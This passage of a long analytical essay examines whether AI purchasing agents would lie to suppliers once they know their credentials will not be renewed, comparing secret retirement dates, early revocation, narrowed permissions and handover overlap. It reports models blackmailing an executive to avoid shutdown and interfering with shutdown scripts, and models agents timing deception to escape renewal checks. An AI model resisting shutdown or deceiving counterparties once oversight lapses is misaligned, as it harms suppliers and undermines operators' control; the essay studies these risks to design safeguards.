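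Smaller models may not react to a last round even when the prompt mentions it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but benefited the group. Human players in the same game reduced their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round. On average, the models' contributions rose slightly at every size.

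When Teo made the final round explicit, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, and Teo regards the exception as noise. The same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. It appears to have responded to whether the game had a fixed end, but not to how close that end was. An agent like this might behave somewhat worse from the day it learned that its renewals would stop, with no further change in the last window. The result is weak evidence about larger models, since Qwen3-235B, from a later generation of the same family, did stop contributing in round ten.

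For comparison, seven models in Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, played prisoner's dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt showed the current round number but gave no hint of when the game would end. Cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five. The models could also exchange messages and make promises, which may have helped keep cooperation high.

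The raw records from that experiment do show a decline, to 76%, but a software fault caused most of it. In 1,498 of 1,920 turns, Kimi K2 used up its allowance of 1,024 tokens before reaching an answer and returned an empty response, which the program recorded as a defection. An operator could make the same mistake in an audit on 30 June by counting requests that failed during the model's shutdown as broken promises.

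### Models that learn they will be replaced

In another group of experiments, models learn that they are about to be shut down. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive planned to shut them down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews this experiment and later ones. Palisade Research found that models interfered with a shutdown script more often when told that they would never run again. Anthropic has since used training to cut blackmail in one of its tests from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original scenario, although other kinds of misconduct have appeared in its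 tests. Blackmail gave the model a way to stay in service, whereas the purchasing agent on 30 June will receive no further credential whatever it does. The researchers had also removed harmless ways for the model to pursue its goal. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an agent would try to prevent its retirement than of whether it would cheat a supplier once retirement was certain.

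### What carries over to an expiring credential

The games show that some capable models change their behaviour abruptly in a round they know is the last, and that others do not. An operator can't use them to estimate how often a purchasing agent would lie on its final day, because the games leave out most of the circumstances in which the agent would decide whether to lie.

Defecting is one of two permitted moves in a prisoner's dilemma, a game played for points, and a model may defect to get the high score the user seems to want. Huynh and colleagues saw how much the stated goal can matter when they removed the risk of loss from their group game, which made every payment a waste. Claude Haiku 4.5 still paid 18 of its 40 units on average, but paid 0.3 after the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. A false promise to a supplier is different because the agent has to deceive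 someone and may have instructions not to. Last-round defection in a game could therefore exaggerate the danger, but it could also understate it because no model in these games had a budget to protect or a manager pressing it to cut costs.

The games also have no renewal check, where a reviewer inspects the model's conduct, possibly missing a defection, and decides whether it may continue. Instead, the other player sees every move and retaliates directly, as a supplier does when it stops dealing with the agent. The results therefore can't show whether the prospect of renewal restrained a model in the first place.

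The prompt in a game also gives the current round and the total number of rounds when the model chooses, whereas a working agent may not have its retirement date in front of it. The games therefore measure what a model does once it has noticed the end, which is the worst case for an operator whose agent might never notice.

None of these experiments used an expiring credential, but an operator could test the effect directly with little extra setup. It could give copies of the same agent an ordering task in which a false promise would secure a better price. The operator would tell some copies that a check and another renewal would follow that evening, others that this credential was their last, and the rest nothing about renewal. If the copies facing a renewal lied no less often than those told nothing, renewal would not be restraining the agent in that task. If they lied less often than the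 copies on their last credential, the difference would measure how much honesty the operator stands to lose on the final day. The operator would have to repeat the test for each model it runs, using the wording of its own systems, because the results above vary with both the model and the wording.

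## Keeping the retirement decision confidential

The operator could try to protect the last window by concealing that it is the last. Suppose the developer has announced nothing, and the company has told only a small planning group that it will switch models on 1 July. The credential that the purchasing agent receives on 30 June looks just like the previous day's. As far as the agent can tell, another renewal may follow, so it still has something to lose by lying. If the agent cannot recognise any window as the last, every window keeps some continuation value, though how much depends on how likely the agent thinks retirement is.

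### The compliance condition with an uncertain end

The earlier thresholds of 89% and 44% were for an agent that doubted one particular renewal and expected a long future if it came. An agent that knows nothing about its retirement date has the same doubt every morning, so its retirement hazard h is equal in every window. An agent that complies receives u in the next window and reaches the one after it with probability 1 − h, so V = u + β(1 − h)V. Solving for V gives

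V = u / (1 − β(1 − h)).

A lie costs the agent this value only if the check catches it and the renewal would otherwise have come. The agent therefore complies when

g ≤ qβ(1 − h)V.

The hazard lowers the right-hand side in two ways. It reduces the chance that there is a renewal to lose, and it makes that renewal worth less because later renewals are also uncertain. The table uses the base numbers (u = 1, g = 10, q = 0.9 and β = 0.99).

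| Hazard per day | Average days to retirement | V | Expected loss from a lie | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | 100 | 89.1 | Comply |
| 0.27% | 365 | 78.7 | 69.9 | Comply |
| 2% | 50 | 33.6 | 29.3 | Comply |
| 5% | 20 | 16.8 | 14.2 | Comply |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 7.4 | Defect |

The agent switches from complying to defecting when the hazard reaches about 7.3% per window, which corresponds to an average of two weeks left. A larger temptation lowers this threshold sharply. If a lie gained the agent 50, it would comply only at hazards below about 0.8%, or an average of more than four months left.

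Above the threshold, secrecy is worse than openness. An agent that thinks each morning that it has a 10% chance of being retired has a reason to lie every day, whereas an agent that knew the true date would lie only on 29 and 30 June. The hazard in the formula is the agent's own estimate, which may differ greatly from the company's plan. Hiding the date helps only if the agent believes it probably has a lot of work ahead.

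### When the agent knows the latest possible date

If the agent knows that it must be retired by a certain day, the decision cannot stay secret in every credential window, because an agent still running on that day knows that the window is its last. A well-known puzzle starts from the same observation and seems to prove that no day can stay secret.

*Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a teacher tells a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday that there will be a test next week, and that nobody will know the day in advance. A student objects that a Friday test would surprise nobody, because by Thursday only Friday would be left. With Friday ruled out, a Wednesday test would be no surprise either, and the same reasoning then rules out Monday. The student concludes that a surprise test is impossible. Yet the teacher can give the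 test on Wednesday and surprise everyone.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the student's argument. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, suggests that the student can complete it only by reading the announcement as partly about itself, meaning that nobody can deduce the date even with this announcement as a premise. That reading is self-contradictory, so the teacher presumably meant something weaker.

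Only the first step of the student's argument holds for the company. An agent still running on the last possible day knows it will be retired that day. But it could rule out the day before only if it were certain that the company would never choose the last day, and it cannot be certain of that if the company picks the date at random.

The last possible retirement date still affects earlier days, because the longer the agent keeps running, the more likely it is that the current window is its last. Suppose the company secretly picks one day in June, with all 30 equally likely, and the agent knows this. On 1 June, the chance that the current window is the last is 1 in 30. If the agent is still running on 21 June, the chance is 1 in 10, and on 29 June it is 1 in 2. If we work back from 30 June using the base numbers, we find that the agent complies through 17 June and lies from 18 June.

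The company could instead draw lots every morning, with a 2% chance of retirement each time and 30 June as the latest date. The table compares both plans against one with a publicly known date. It assumes that the company follows its renewal rule and that the agent tells a lie every day of the dangerous period until the check catches it or the company retires it.

| Plan for June | Days on which the agent would lie | Chance that it is still scheduled to run then | Expected lies | Average days of scheduled service |
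|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date, 30 June | 29 and 30 June | 100% | 1.1 | 30 |
| One secret day, all equally likely | 18 to 30 June | 43% | 0.48 | 15.5 |
| 2% draw each morning, 30 June at the latest | 29 and 30 June | 57% | 0.62 | 22.7 |

Both secret plans reduce the expected number of lies, even though the plan with one secret day makes the agent willing to lie over a much longer period. Much of the reduction comes from the company often retiring the model before the dangerous days arrive, which means giving up some of the model's work. A company that already has a good successor may not mind losing a week or two of the old model's service.

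Choosing better odds would not remove the problem. Chow reports an unpublished result by Karl Narveson, who looked for the odds that make a weekly quiz as surprising as possible on average. A quiz counts as more surprising the less likely it was, given that it had not happened yet. The best odds are between 16% and 18% for each day from Monday to Thursday, and 32% for Friday. Nearly a third of the quizzes therefore fall on Friday, when they surprise nobody. Moving some of them earlier would make quizzes on the other days easier to predict. In a week with those odds, the purchasing agent would lie on all five days.

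### Small doubts about the length of the game

Secrecy is more useful than these calculations suggest because it can keep suppliers from withdrawing early, which could spread misconduct back through the spring. Early withdrawal depends on common knowledge of the date, meaning that everyone knows the date, knows that the others know it, and so on without limit.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, shows how little doubt about the number of rounds is enough for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability close to 1, they know it exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for a number of layers that grows with the length of the game. The length deviates from its average by only an exponentially small amount. The result establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not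 that players will find it or that anyone who reaches a round they know to be the last will cooperate there.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) separates good conduct before the end from good conduct at the end. In its model, two partners each know when they will leave but not when the other will, and the partnership ends when either leaves. In each period, a partner can work, which lowers that partner's payoff by P and raises the other's by a larger amount R, or shirk. Each partner shirks in their own last period. But a partner whose last period is tomorrow still works today, because the other does not know this and will work tomorrow only if nobody has shirked.

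If the partners' leaving dates are independent and each stays for another period with probability δ, this arrangement is stable when δ² is at least P/R. With R twice as large as P, δ must be at least 71%. The arrangement is more fragile when the partners are likely to leave together, because a partner in their second-last period then expects the other to shirk next period whatever they do now. In the same example, it can work only if the chance that the dates are tied is below one third. Above one third, Salmi constructs a more complicated equilibrium in which the partners cooperate for a long time and then start to randomise. This equilibrium exists for almost any correlation short of certainty, as long as the chance of leaving in any one period is small enough.

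Salmi suggests that organisations may do better to tell employees about coming changes privately instead of publicly. For the purchasing agent, this would help before the last day but not on it. If the agent had found the date and its suppliers had not, it would protect its record through 29 June, because the suppliers would still be willing to trade on 30 June, and it would cheat them that day. Keeping suppliers uninformed prevents an early collapse of trade, but secrecy can protect them on the final day only if the agent does not know the date either.

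### Experiments with hidden and random endings

People who do not know which round is the last tend not to change their behaviour in it, but it is less clear that they cooperate more over the whole game. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, had 80 students play one long prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. They told one group that the game would last 22 periods and another only that it would last at least 22. For two more groups, a random draw after period 22 determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 1 in 6 for one group and 5 in 6 for the other.

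Over the first 22 periods, the students cooperated 41.8% of the time with a known end, 51.1% with an unknown end, 60.0% with the low chance of continuing, and 61.3% with the high chance. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only ten pairs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Cooperation dropped significantly in the last three periods only when the students knew when the end would come. Cooperation was almost the same with the low and high chances of continuing, although in theory only the high chance could support it.

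Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found a clearer advantage for random endings. The study compared random endings with fixed endings of the same expected length, using many short games that students played with a new partner each time. Students cooperated more when the end was random, starting with the first round. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. Experience may explain why the two studies differ. In a later version of their paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011) suggest that players may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect.

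The purchasing agent faces a renewal rule rather than a strategic opponent, so the closest experiment is one in which people played against a program. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told 100 students the probability of another round and that their computer opponent would cooperate until the student defected, then defect for the rest of the game. Given the payoffs, cooperating was the better plan only when the probability of another round was above 50%. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when that probability was 10% to 76% when it was 70%, so the students responded strongly to the hazard, much as the compliance condition predicts.

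The students also became less willing to cooperate as a game went on, which the formula leaves out. Although the probability of another round stayed constant within each game, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round four than in round one, after allowing for other influences. Duffy and colleagues think that some were "sniping", or trying to defect in exactly the round that would turn out to be the last. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective reasoning did this more. A capable agent might gamble in a similar way, particularly if it knew that models usually last about a year and that its own had been running for eleven months.

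Not knowing when the end will come can also make people nervous. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) let 384 participants choose whether to learn how many rounds they would play, between 7 and 17. About 22% preferred not to know. When both players knew the length, cooperation fell from 38% in the second-to-last round to 14% in the last. When neither knew, it fell only from 33% to 30%.

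The uninformed pairs cooperated more than the informed pairs at first but less after round four, apparently because any later round might be the last and players feared being exploited in it. Neither the difference in the middle rounds nor the difference in total earnings was statistically significant. There were few uninformed pairs, and they had chosen not to know the game's length, so they may have been more trusting to begin with. When only one player knew the length, that player tended to exploit the other in the last round. An agent that had found out its retirement date might do the same to suppliers that had not.

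The earlier comparison of fixed and random endings suggested that language models may respond more to the wording of a termination rule than to the probability it states. The experiments with people are therefore only a guide to what could go wrong, and the operator would still have to test its own agent.

### Who does not know the date

Leaks are least likely if only the company's planning group knows the retirement date, but then the people who depend on the agent cannot prepare. A department may schedule a large purchase for the first week of July, before the new model has handled one. The planning group also has to arrange and test the replacement without leaving traces where the agent works, which is difficult if the agent can read the company's calendar or code.

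Telling everyone except the agent lets staff and suppliers prepare, but many more people can then give the date away. A supplier might mention the changeover in an email about delivery times. The company would have to filter the agent's messages, web pages and software warnings, and some of that material is useful for the agent's work. A filter that first appeared in June would itself be a clue, so the company would need to run it all year.

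If the company decides by random draw at each renewal whether to retire the model, nobody knows the date in advance, so nobody can leak it. The company can even publish the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a teacher who decides by lot each day whether to give a quiz has to prepare one every day and accept that there may be too many or too few. The company would face similar drawbacks. With a 2% chance of retirement each morning, the model has a 13% chance of being retired within a week and a 13% chance of still running after 100 days. The company would need a tested successor ready every morning, and it would sometimes give up a model that was working well.

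The draw is useful only if managers always follow its result. If they ignored inconvenient results during busy weeks, an agent with access to the records could learn that retirement came only in quiet weeks. When managers do follow the draw, sniping is unlikely to succeed. The next possible day is always the most likely single date for retirement, but under the 2% draw the odds against it are still 49 to 1.

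### Notice to customers and rented models

Customers need developers to tell them in advance when a model will be retired. Anthropic warns that requests to a retired model will fail and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date. A developer that withdrew models without warning would break working systems, which could easily do more harm than a few false promises. This is a strong objection to secrecy by developers, but a weaker one to secrecy by an operator, which can receive the notice, test the successor and keep its own changeover date secret. The purchasing agent's suppliers may have nothing to migrate if the identifier stays the same.

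However, an operator that rents its model cannot hide a retirement date that the developer has published. Once the agent has read that the model closes on 1 July, the company can only choose a secret day before then. The two secret plans for June are therefore the best that many operators could do. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sets the date itself and can keep it secret more easily, though it would have to avoid creating a deadline that the agent can read about, such as the end of a hardware lease.

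When an operator gives notice of retirement, an agent that has received none can be sure of about 60 more days of work. Those days alone make its expected loss from a lie about 40, whatever it believes about the more distant future. A policy of hiding dates removes this assurance, because if the operator is known to switch models without warning, the agent could be replaced on any day.

Suppose a lie would gain the agent 35. Under the notice policy, it would comply until the last two days. Under a secret policy with a 2% hazard, the expected loss is only 29.3, so it would lie from the start. Secrecy makes the future doubtful in every window. When the gain from lying is large, that is worse than limiting the doubt to a few days when the company can be on guard.

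### Trust between developers and models

Some developers are moving towards telling models more about their retirement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not commit the company to acting on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked Anthropic to standardise the process and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

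Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the interviewers told it about its deployment and how users had responded to it, then asked what it would like. It said it was interested in continuing to share its reflections, and agreed when they suggested a blog. Anthropic planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months and kept it available to paying users. Anthropic says it aims to build "high-trust relationships" with its models, despite its uncertainty about their moral status.

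Part of the reason is safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk through training and by handling retirement in ways that models find less concerning. The test results could also support secrecy, since a model can't resist a replacement it doesn't know about. But an agent could learn of a hidden plan from company email, as the models in the blackmail experiment did, and it would then have evidence that its operator had been concealing the decision.

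Concealing the decision could also make the interviews less informative. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on the context, whether it believes the interview is legitimate, and how much it trusts the company. A model trained on public accounts of developers misleading earlier models might have less reason to answer frankly. No experiment described here has measured that effect, so its size is unknown.

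Starlight (2026) goes further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, a self-described unfinished essay, and objects to the way labs retire models. Starlight argues that many models, particularly older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own deprecation. Newer models are much less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the developer. Their calmer answers could equally mean that training has worked as intended, and what a model writes about its retirement is weak evidence of what it would do with a credential on its last day. If Starlight is right, hiding the retirement date would leave models' objection to deprecation unresolved and give them a second grievance about the secrecy.

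An operator can avoid some of this damage by withholding the date without lying about it. The company could state in the purchasing agent's instructions that it may change models on any morning and does not announce the day in advance. The agent would then find no deception in the company's other messages. But it would also know that each window might be its last. The company would therefore have to change models rarely enough, and show the agent enough of that record, to keep the agent's estimate of the chance of replacement below the level at which lying would benefit it.

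## Revoking the credential before it expires

An operator that cannot hide the retirement date can still revoke the last credential early. The purchasing agent's final credential starts at nine on 30 June and would normally work until nine the next morning, but the company could cancel it at noon. How much this helps depends on how soon the suppliers learn of the cancellation and whether the agent expected it.

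### How a supplier learns of a revocation

A supplier that checks only a credential's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked one. The supplier needs newer information from the company to reject it.

One source of revocation information is a status list. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a signed file in which every credential has a numbered position. A single bit at that position can record whether the credential is still valid, so one compressed file can cover millions of credentials. The supplier downloads the whole file and looks up the number written in the credential, so the company does not learn which agent the supplier was checking. The IETF has approved the specification and was editing it for publication in November 2026.

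A supplier can also ask the company's server about a particular token, a method called token introspection. The answer is up to date, but the supplier has to contact the server for every token it checks.

Alternatively, the company can send a notice. Kasselman and colleagues describe a system of security events that suppliers can subscribe to, though they are not required to. A supplier that receives notice of a revocation must stop using any earlier decision it saved and enforce the change without undue delay.

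Suppliers also decide how old their information may be. A status list can include a suggested interval between updates, but Looker and colleagues leave the actual interval to the relying party. A supplier that has never set up status lists would ignore the reference to one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that once agents deal with other organisations, the deploying organisation can no longer reach some of the controls on them.

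### How long a revoked credential still works

A revoked credential keeps working at a supplier until it expires or the supplier learns of the revocation, whichever comes first. Suppose the company publishes a new status list as soon as it revokes a credential, and most of the purchasing agent's suppliers download the list every five minutes, but one depot uses an offline terminal that checks only the signature and the expiry time.

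| Supplier's check | Still works after revocation at noon on 30 June | Still works after revocation at 8:58 on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the company at every order | Almost no time | Almost no time |
| Downloads the list every 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 2 minutes |
| Offline terminal | 21 hours | 2 minutes |

After the noon revocation, the agent's last window is five minutes at most suppliers but 21 hours at the depot. If the agent could gain as much from a false promise to the depot as from one to any other supplier, the revocation has barely reduced what the agent can gain.

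The five-minute delay can also grow to nearly ten. If the company publishes a list every five minutes, a credential revoked just after noon first appears as revoked in the 12:05 list. A supplier that downloaded the old list seconds before 12:05 and keeps it for five minutes will accept the credential until almost 12:10. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the five minutes from the download because this spreads the load on the server. For critical uses, they suggest counting from when the company signed the list, which would bring the delay back to about five minutes.

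An expiry time on the list can limit the delay at the depot. Suppliers must not rely on an expired list, so if the terminal's list expired after four hours, the depot would have to fetch a new one or stop accepting agents. The company would avoid 21 hours of exposure but risk the depot turning away honest agents when its connection fails.

The agent may learn of the revocation before some of its suppliers do. When the first supplier rejects an order at 12:05, the agent has evidence that its access is ending, and it may still have most of a day of access at the depot. Its software could also download the status list, since the specification allows a credential's holder to check the list.

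Because the company runs the agent, it can avoid much of this if it stops sending requests to the old model. The model then makes no more choices, whatever the suppliers have saved. Revocation is still useful for anything the company cannot switch off, such as a forgotten copy of the agent or a private key left on a server. However, tokens that the agent obtained with its credential may still work after revocation, because some services can check them without contacting the issuer. Stopping the model early affects its incentives in the same way as revoking its credential early, so the rest of the argument applies to both.

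### Short lifetimes as a substitute for revocation

Many operators that issue short-lived credentials will have little machinery for revoking them, because a main attraction of short lifetimes was not needing it. The same idea has been changing the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set out a schedule for shortening those certificates' lifetimes. Among certificate issuers, 25 voted for it, none against, and five abstained. Four browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, also voted for it. The ballot argues that revocation fails because it needs prompt action by several parties, and that issuers do not consistently revoke certificates on time even when the rules set a deadline. It calls validity periods, by contrast, "incredibly reliable".

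The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* has limited new website certificates to 200 days since March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Certificates that last seven days or less count as short-lived and, according to the certificate seller DigiCert, need no revocation support. DigiCert adds that browsers often ignore revocation data.

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service, has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is so unreliable that many people remain exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the service, planned the six-day certificates without the web addresses that a browser would use to check for revocation.

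The rules for status answers help explain why the loss is small. An issuer's answer that a certificate is good may be valid for eight hours to ten days. A browser that had saved a ten-day answer could accept a 160-hour certificate until it expired, even if the issuer had revoked it.

Adoption of short-lived certificates has been slow. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026) reports that the vast majority of its certificates had 90-day lifetimes in July, and that it plans to lower the maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Six-day certificates remain optional because many website owners have not fully automated renewal.

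The web's experience is a good guide to how reliable revocation is, but it is less useful for deciding how short a credential's lifetime needs to be. The ballot covers stolen keys and outdated or wrongly issued certificates, where shortening the exposure from 90 days to six removes most of the danger. An agent that knows it will soon be retired can wait until its final hours to misbehave, and it can make a false promise in minutes, so even six days may be too long.

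Revocation therefore adds most when credentials last much longer than the delay before a revocation takes effect. With a check every five minutes, revoking a 24-hour credential can remove almost a day of access. Revoking a one-hour credential can remove at most 55 minutes, and revoking a five-minute task token removes none. The company could shorten its credentials instead of building a revocation system, though Looker and colleagues note that reissuing credentials often increases the load on the issuer's servers.

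### When the agent can predict the revocation

Suppose every supplier checks instantly, and the company always revokes the credential 24 hours before retirement. An agent that knows both the retirement date and this habit will work out when the credential will be revoked. Its last window is now 29 June, so it lies on 28 and 29 June instead of 29 and 30 June. The company still expects 1.1 false promises and has lost a day of work. Revoking the credential a week before retirement would likewise move the lies a week earlier.

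Revoking the credential at noon on 30 June does no better. The agent's last window then lasts three hours and is worth 10.125 to it, which is 0.125 for an eighth of a day's ordinary work plus 10 from lying. By lying on 29 June, it would gain 10 and risk an expected 0.9 × 0.99 × 10.125, or 9.02. It would lie on both days, as it would without the revocation, because shortening the window does not reduce the gain from a single lie.

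The agent cannot do this subtraction if the revocation comes at an unpredictable moment. Choosing a random day in June has the same effect as the secret retirement day considered earlier. It reduces the expected number of lies but shortens the model's service by about half a month.

Revocation can end access in the middle of a window, while a random draw can end it only at renewal. With the draw alone, an agent that has just passed in the morning can count on 24 hours of access. If the company may also revoke at any minute, a fraud that takes 12 hours to pay out might fail halfway. If the revocation were equally likely at any time in those 24 hours, an agent that started as soon as the window opened would have an even chance of finishing, so a fraud worth 10 would be worth 5 on average. An agent that knew the window was its last would still try, since it would have nothing to lose, but the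 company would lose less on average. The company could extend this protection to instant payments by holding large ones for a day and cancelling any still pending when it revokes the credential.

A stronger method is for the company to revoke the credential as soon as the developer publishes a retirement date, so that the agent never works through a period it knows to be its last. Before then, the agent knows only that a notice could come at any time. If it expects about another year of work on average, it has far more to lose than to gain from a lie.

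The company has to revoke the credential before the agent reads the notice. A program could check the developer's published date every five minutes and revoke automatically, which leaves a gap of about ten minutes at suppliers that check credential status every five minutes. The depot is again the weak point, because an agent that read the notice during the gap could use the rest of its credential there.

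This method gives up the model's work during the notice period. For a model that would have run for 14 months, 60 days is about a seventh of its working life. The company could keep most of that time by revoking the credential only when the notice appears in the material its software passes to the model, because the model's incentives change at that point. But the software might fail to recognise a mention of the retirement date, and anyone who knew about the rule could disable the agent by emailing it a copy of the notice.

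### Narrowing the agent's permissions

The company can leave the credential in place but reduce what the agent may do with it, for example by granting fewer permissions at each daily renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking an agent's authority every time it calls a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A company that ran this check on its own systems could lower a spending limit at any time without waiting for its suppliers. However, the paper lists enforcement while an agent is running as one of the main unsolved problems.

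A lower limit caps the damage but does not give the agent a reason to behave in the last window. The agent would misbehave then for a gain of 2 as readily as for a gain of 10.

The timing of the cut matters. Suppose a lie gains 10 before new limits take effect and 2 afterward, while the agent's ordinary work stays worth 1 a day. The agent knows the schedule, and the morning check still catches 90% of lies.

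| Lower limits start | Days on which the agent would lie | Expected total gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29 and 30 June | 11 |
| 30 June | 29 and 30 June | 10.2 |
| 24 June | 23 and 30 June | 10.2 |
| 21 June | 30 June | 2 |

Cutting the limits a week before retirement achieves little, because the agent tells its large lie on 23 June, the last day it can. The seven restricted days that follow are worth only 8.68 to it, so the lie gains it 10 for an expected loss of 7.73. Starting the lower limits on 21 June works because the agent still has enough honest work left to lose. The ten restricted days are worth 11.39, which raises the expected loss from lying on 20 June to 10.15, just enough to keep the agent honest.

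The cut therefore has to reduce the gain from lying by more than it reduces the value of honest work. If the limits also shrank ordinary work to a fifth of its value, the agent would lie on both 29 and 30 June, even though each lie would gain it only 2. A good restriction would let the purchasing agent place routine orders at list price but require a person to approve any promise about future business. A spending limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, because five payments of 2 add up to 10.

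A sudden restriction, such as a message filter that first appears in June, can hint at a confidential retirement date. It would reveal less if restrictions also came and went at other times of year.

### Unfinished work, broken promises and false alarms

If a company revokes an agent's credential at noon, the agent may have ordered goods without arranging delivery, or agreed a price without confirming it. Someone then has to find and finish those tasks, and a supplier may be unsure whether to honour an order that arrived a minute before the revocation. Narrower permissions cause less disruption, because the company can block new commitments while letting the agent complete old ones.

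Early revocation can also break promises to customers. A developer that withdrew a model from everyone when it announced the retirement would deny customers the notice period it had promised, and could justify this only under a safety exception such as OpenAI's. An operator that stops using a model early breaks no promise to the developer, but if it sells the agent's services, its customers may have planned on having the agent until 1 July.

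Automatic revocation will sometimes be wrong. Developers have published conflicting retirement dates for the same model, and a program that monitors those dates could revoke the credential of an agent that had months left. Frequent mistakes would also lower the agent's continuation value, just as wrongful refusals at renewal do.

Mistakes do less harm when a credential is suspended rather than revoked. The web's rules do not allow issuers to list a certificate as suspended, but the status list for tokens has a separate value for suspension, so a company could pause an agent, investigate and restore it. Looker and colleagues warn that this value reveals more to outsiders than a simple valid or invalid would. For example, a supplier that saw the purchasing agent suspended in June might guess the reason.

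### Employees who are about to leave

Some employers cut off a person's computer access on the day they resign. Hanley and Montelibano (2011) reported in *Insider Threat Control* that many people who stole their employer's information took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Their report drew on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of insider crimes.

These cases come from known thefts, so they cannot show what share of departing employees steal. They also do not show that people steal because dismissal no longer threatens them. Someone moving to a competitor may gain more from stealing customer lists because they now have a use for them. A retiring model usually has no next employer, so the same pattern may not appear in agents.

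An employer that cuts access at the first signal, on the day an employee resigns, may still act too late. The employee decided to leave earlier and could have copied files before telling anyone. Hanley and Montelibano therefore also suggest searching email logs from the previous 30 days for large amounts of data that the employee sent outside the organisation.

Dismissal is a closer match for model retirement, because the employer chooses the date and can disable the account before telling the employee. An operator that sets the retirement date itself can likewise revoke its agent's credential before telling the agent. If the developer announces the date publicly, however, the agent may read the announcement before the operator revokes the credential.

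Staff who expect to lose access the moment they resign have a reason to give as little notice as possible, or to copy what they want beforehand. Operators do not face this problem with an agent. It does not choose when to announce its retirement, so immediate revocation cannot make it hide the date from the company.

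## Overlapping the last credential with the successor's

If the company revokes the purchasing agent's credential early, orders are left half finished and nobody knows their history. It could instead start the successor before the old model stops, so that both have valid credentials for several days. During the overlap, the outgoing agent has less to misuse, and the successor can check its work. The old model may also have something to lose on its last day, if it cares what happens to its replacement.

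### The handover, day by day

Suppose the outgoing agent's credential runs from day 1 to day 10, which is 30 June, and the successor's starts on day 6. The handover might go as follows.

| Day | Date | Outgoing agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 21 to 25 June | Trades as usual | Not yet running |
| 6 | 26 June | Hands over its open orders and stops making promises | Receives its own credential and asks suppliers to confirm the orders |
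| 7 to 9 | 27 to 29 June | Completes orders that are nearly done | Takes new orders and audits the old ones |
| 10 | 30 June | Answers questions and closes its last orders | Does everything else |
| After 10 | From 1 July | Retired | Handles complaints about either agent's orders |

The company should compile the list of open orders from its own records and the suppliers' messages, because the outgoing agent could leave a false promise off a list it wrote.

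Both agents act under one identifier, so suppliers deal with a single customer throughout. Each agent still needs its own key, and the company needs a log of which credential belonged to which model. Many companies could not keep such a log today, because agents that share a key look identical in the records. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys.

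The calculations below assume ten daily credentials rather than a single ten-day credential, which would cover the same dates but remove nine morning checks and make the last window ten days long. Either way, an agent that had not known about the retirement learns of it from the handover.

### Less to misuse, and a second observer

Moving work to the successor reduces what the outgoing agent can gain from a lie, but the agent can lie before the work moves. Suppose a lie gains it 10 through day 5 and 2 afterwards, and the successor takes half of its ordinary work. The outgoing agent's last five days are worth 4.37 to it. Lying on day 5 gains it 10 and loses it an expected 3.90 of that value, so it lies. The same thing happened when the company cut its spending limits too late.

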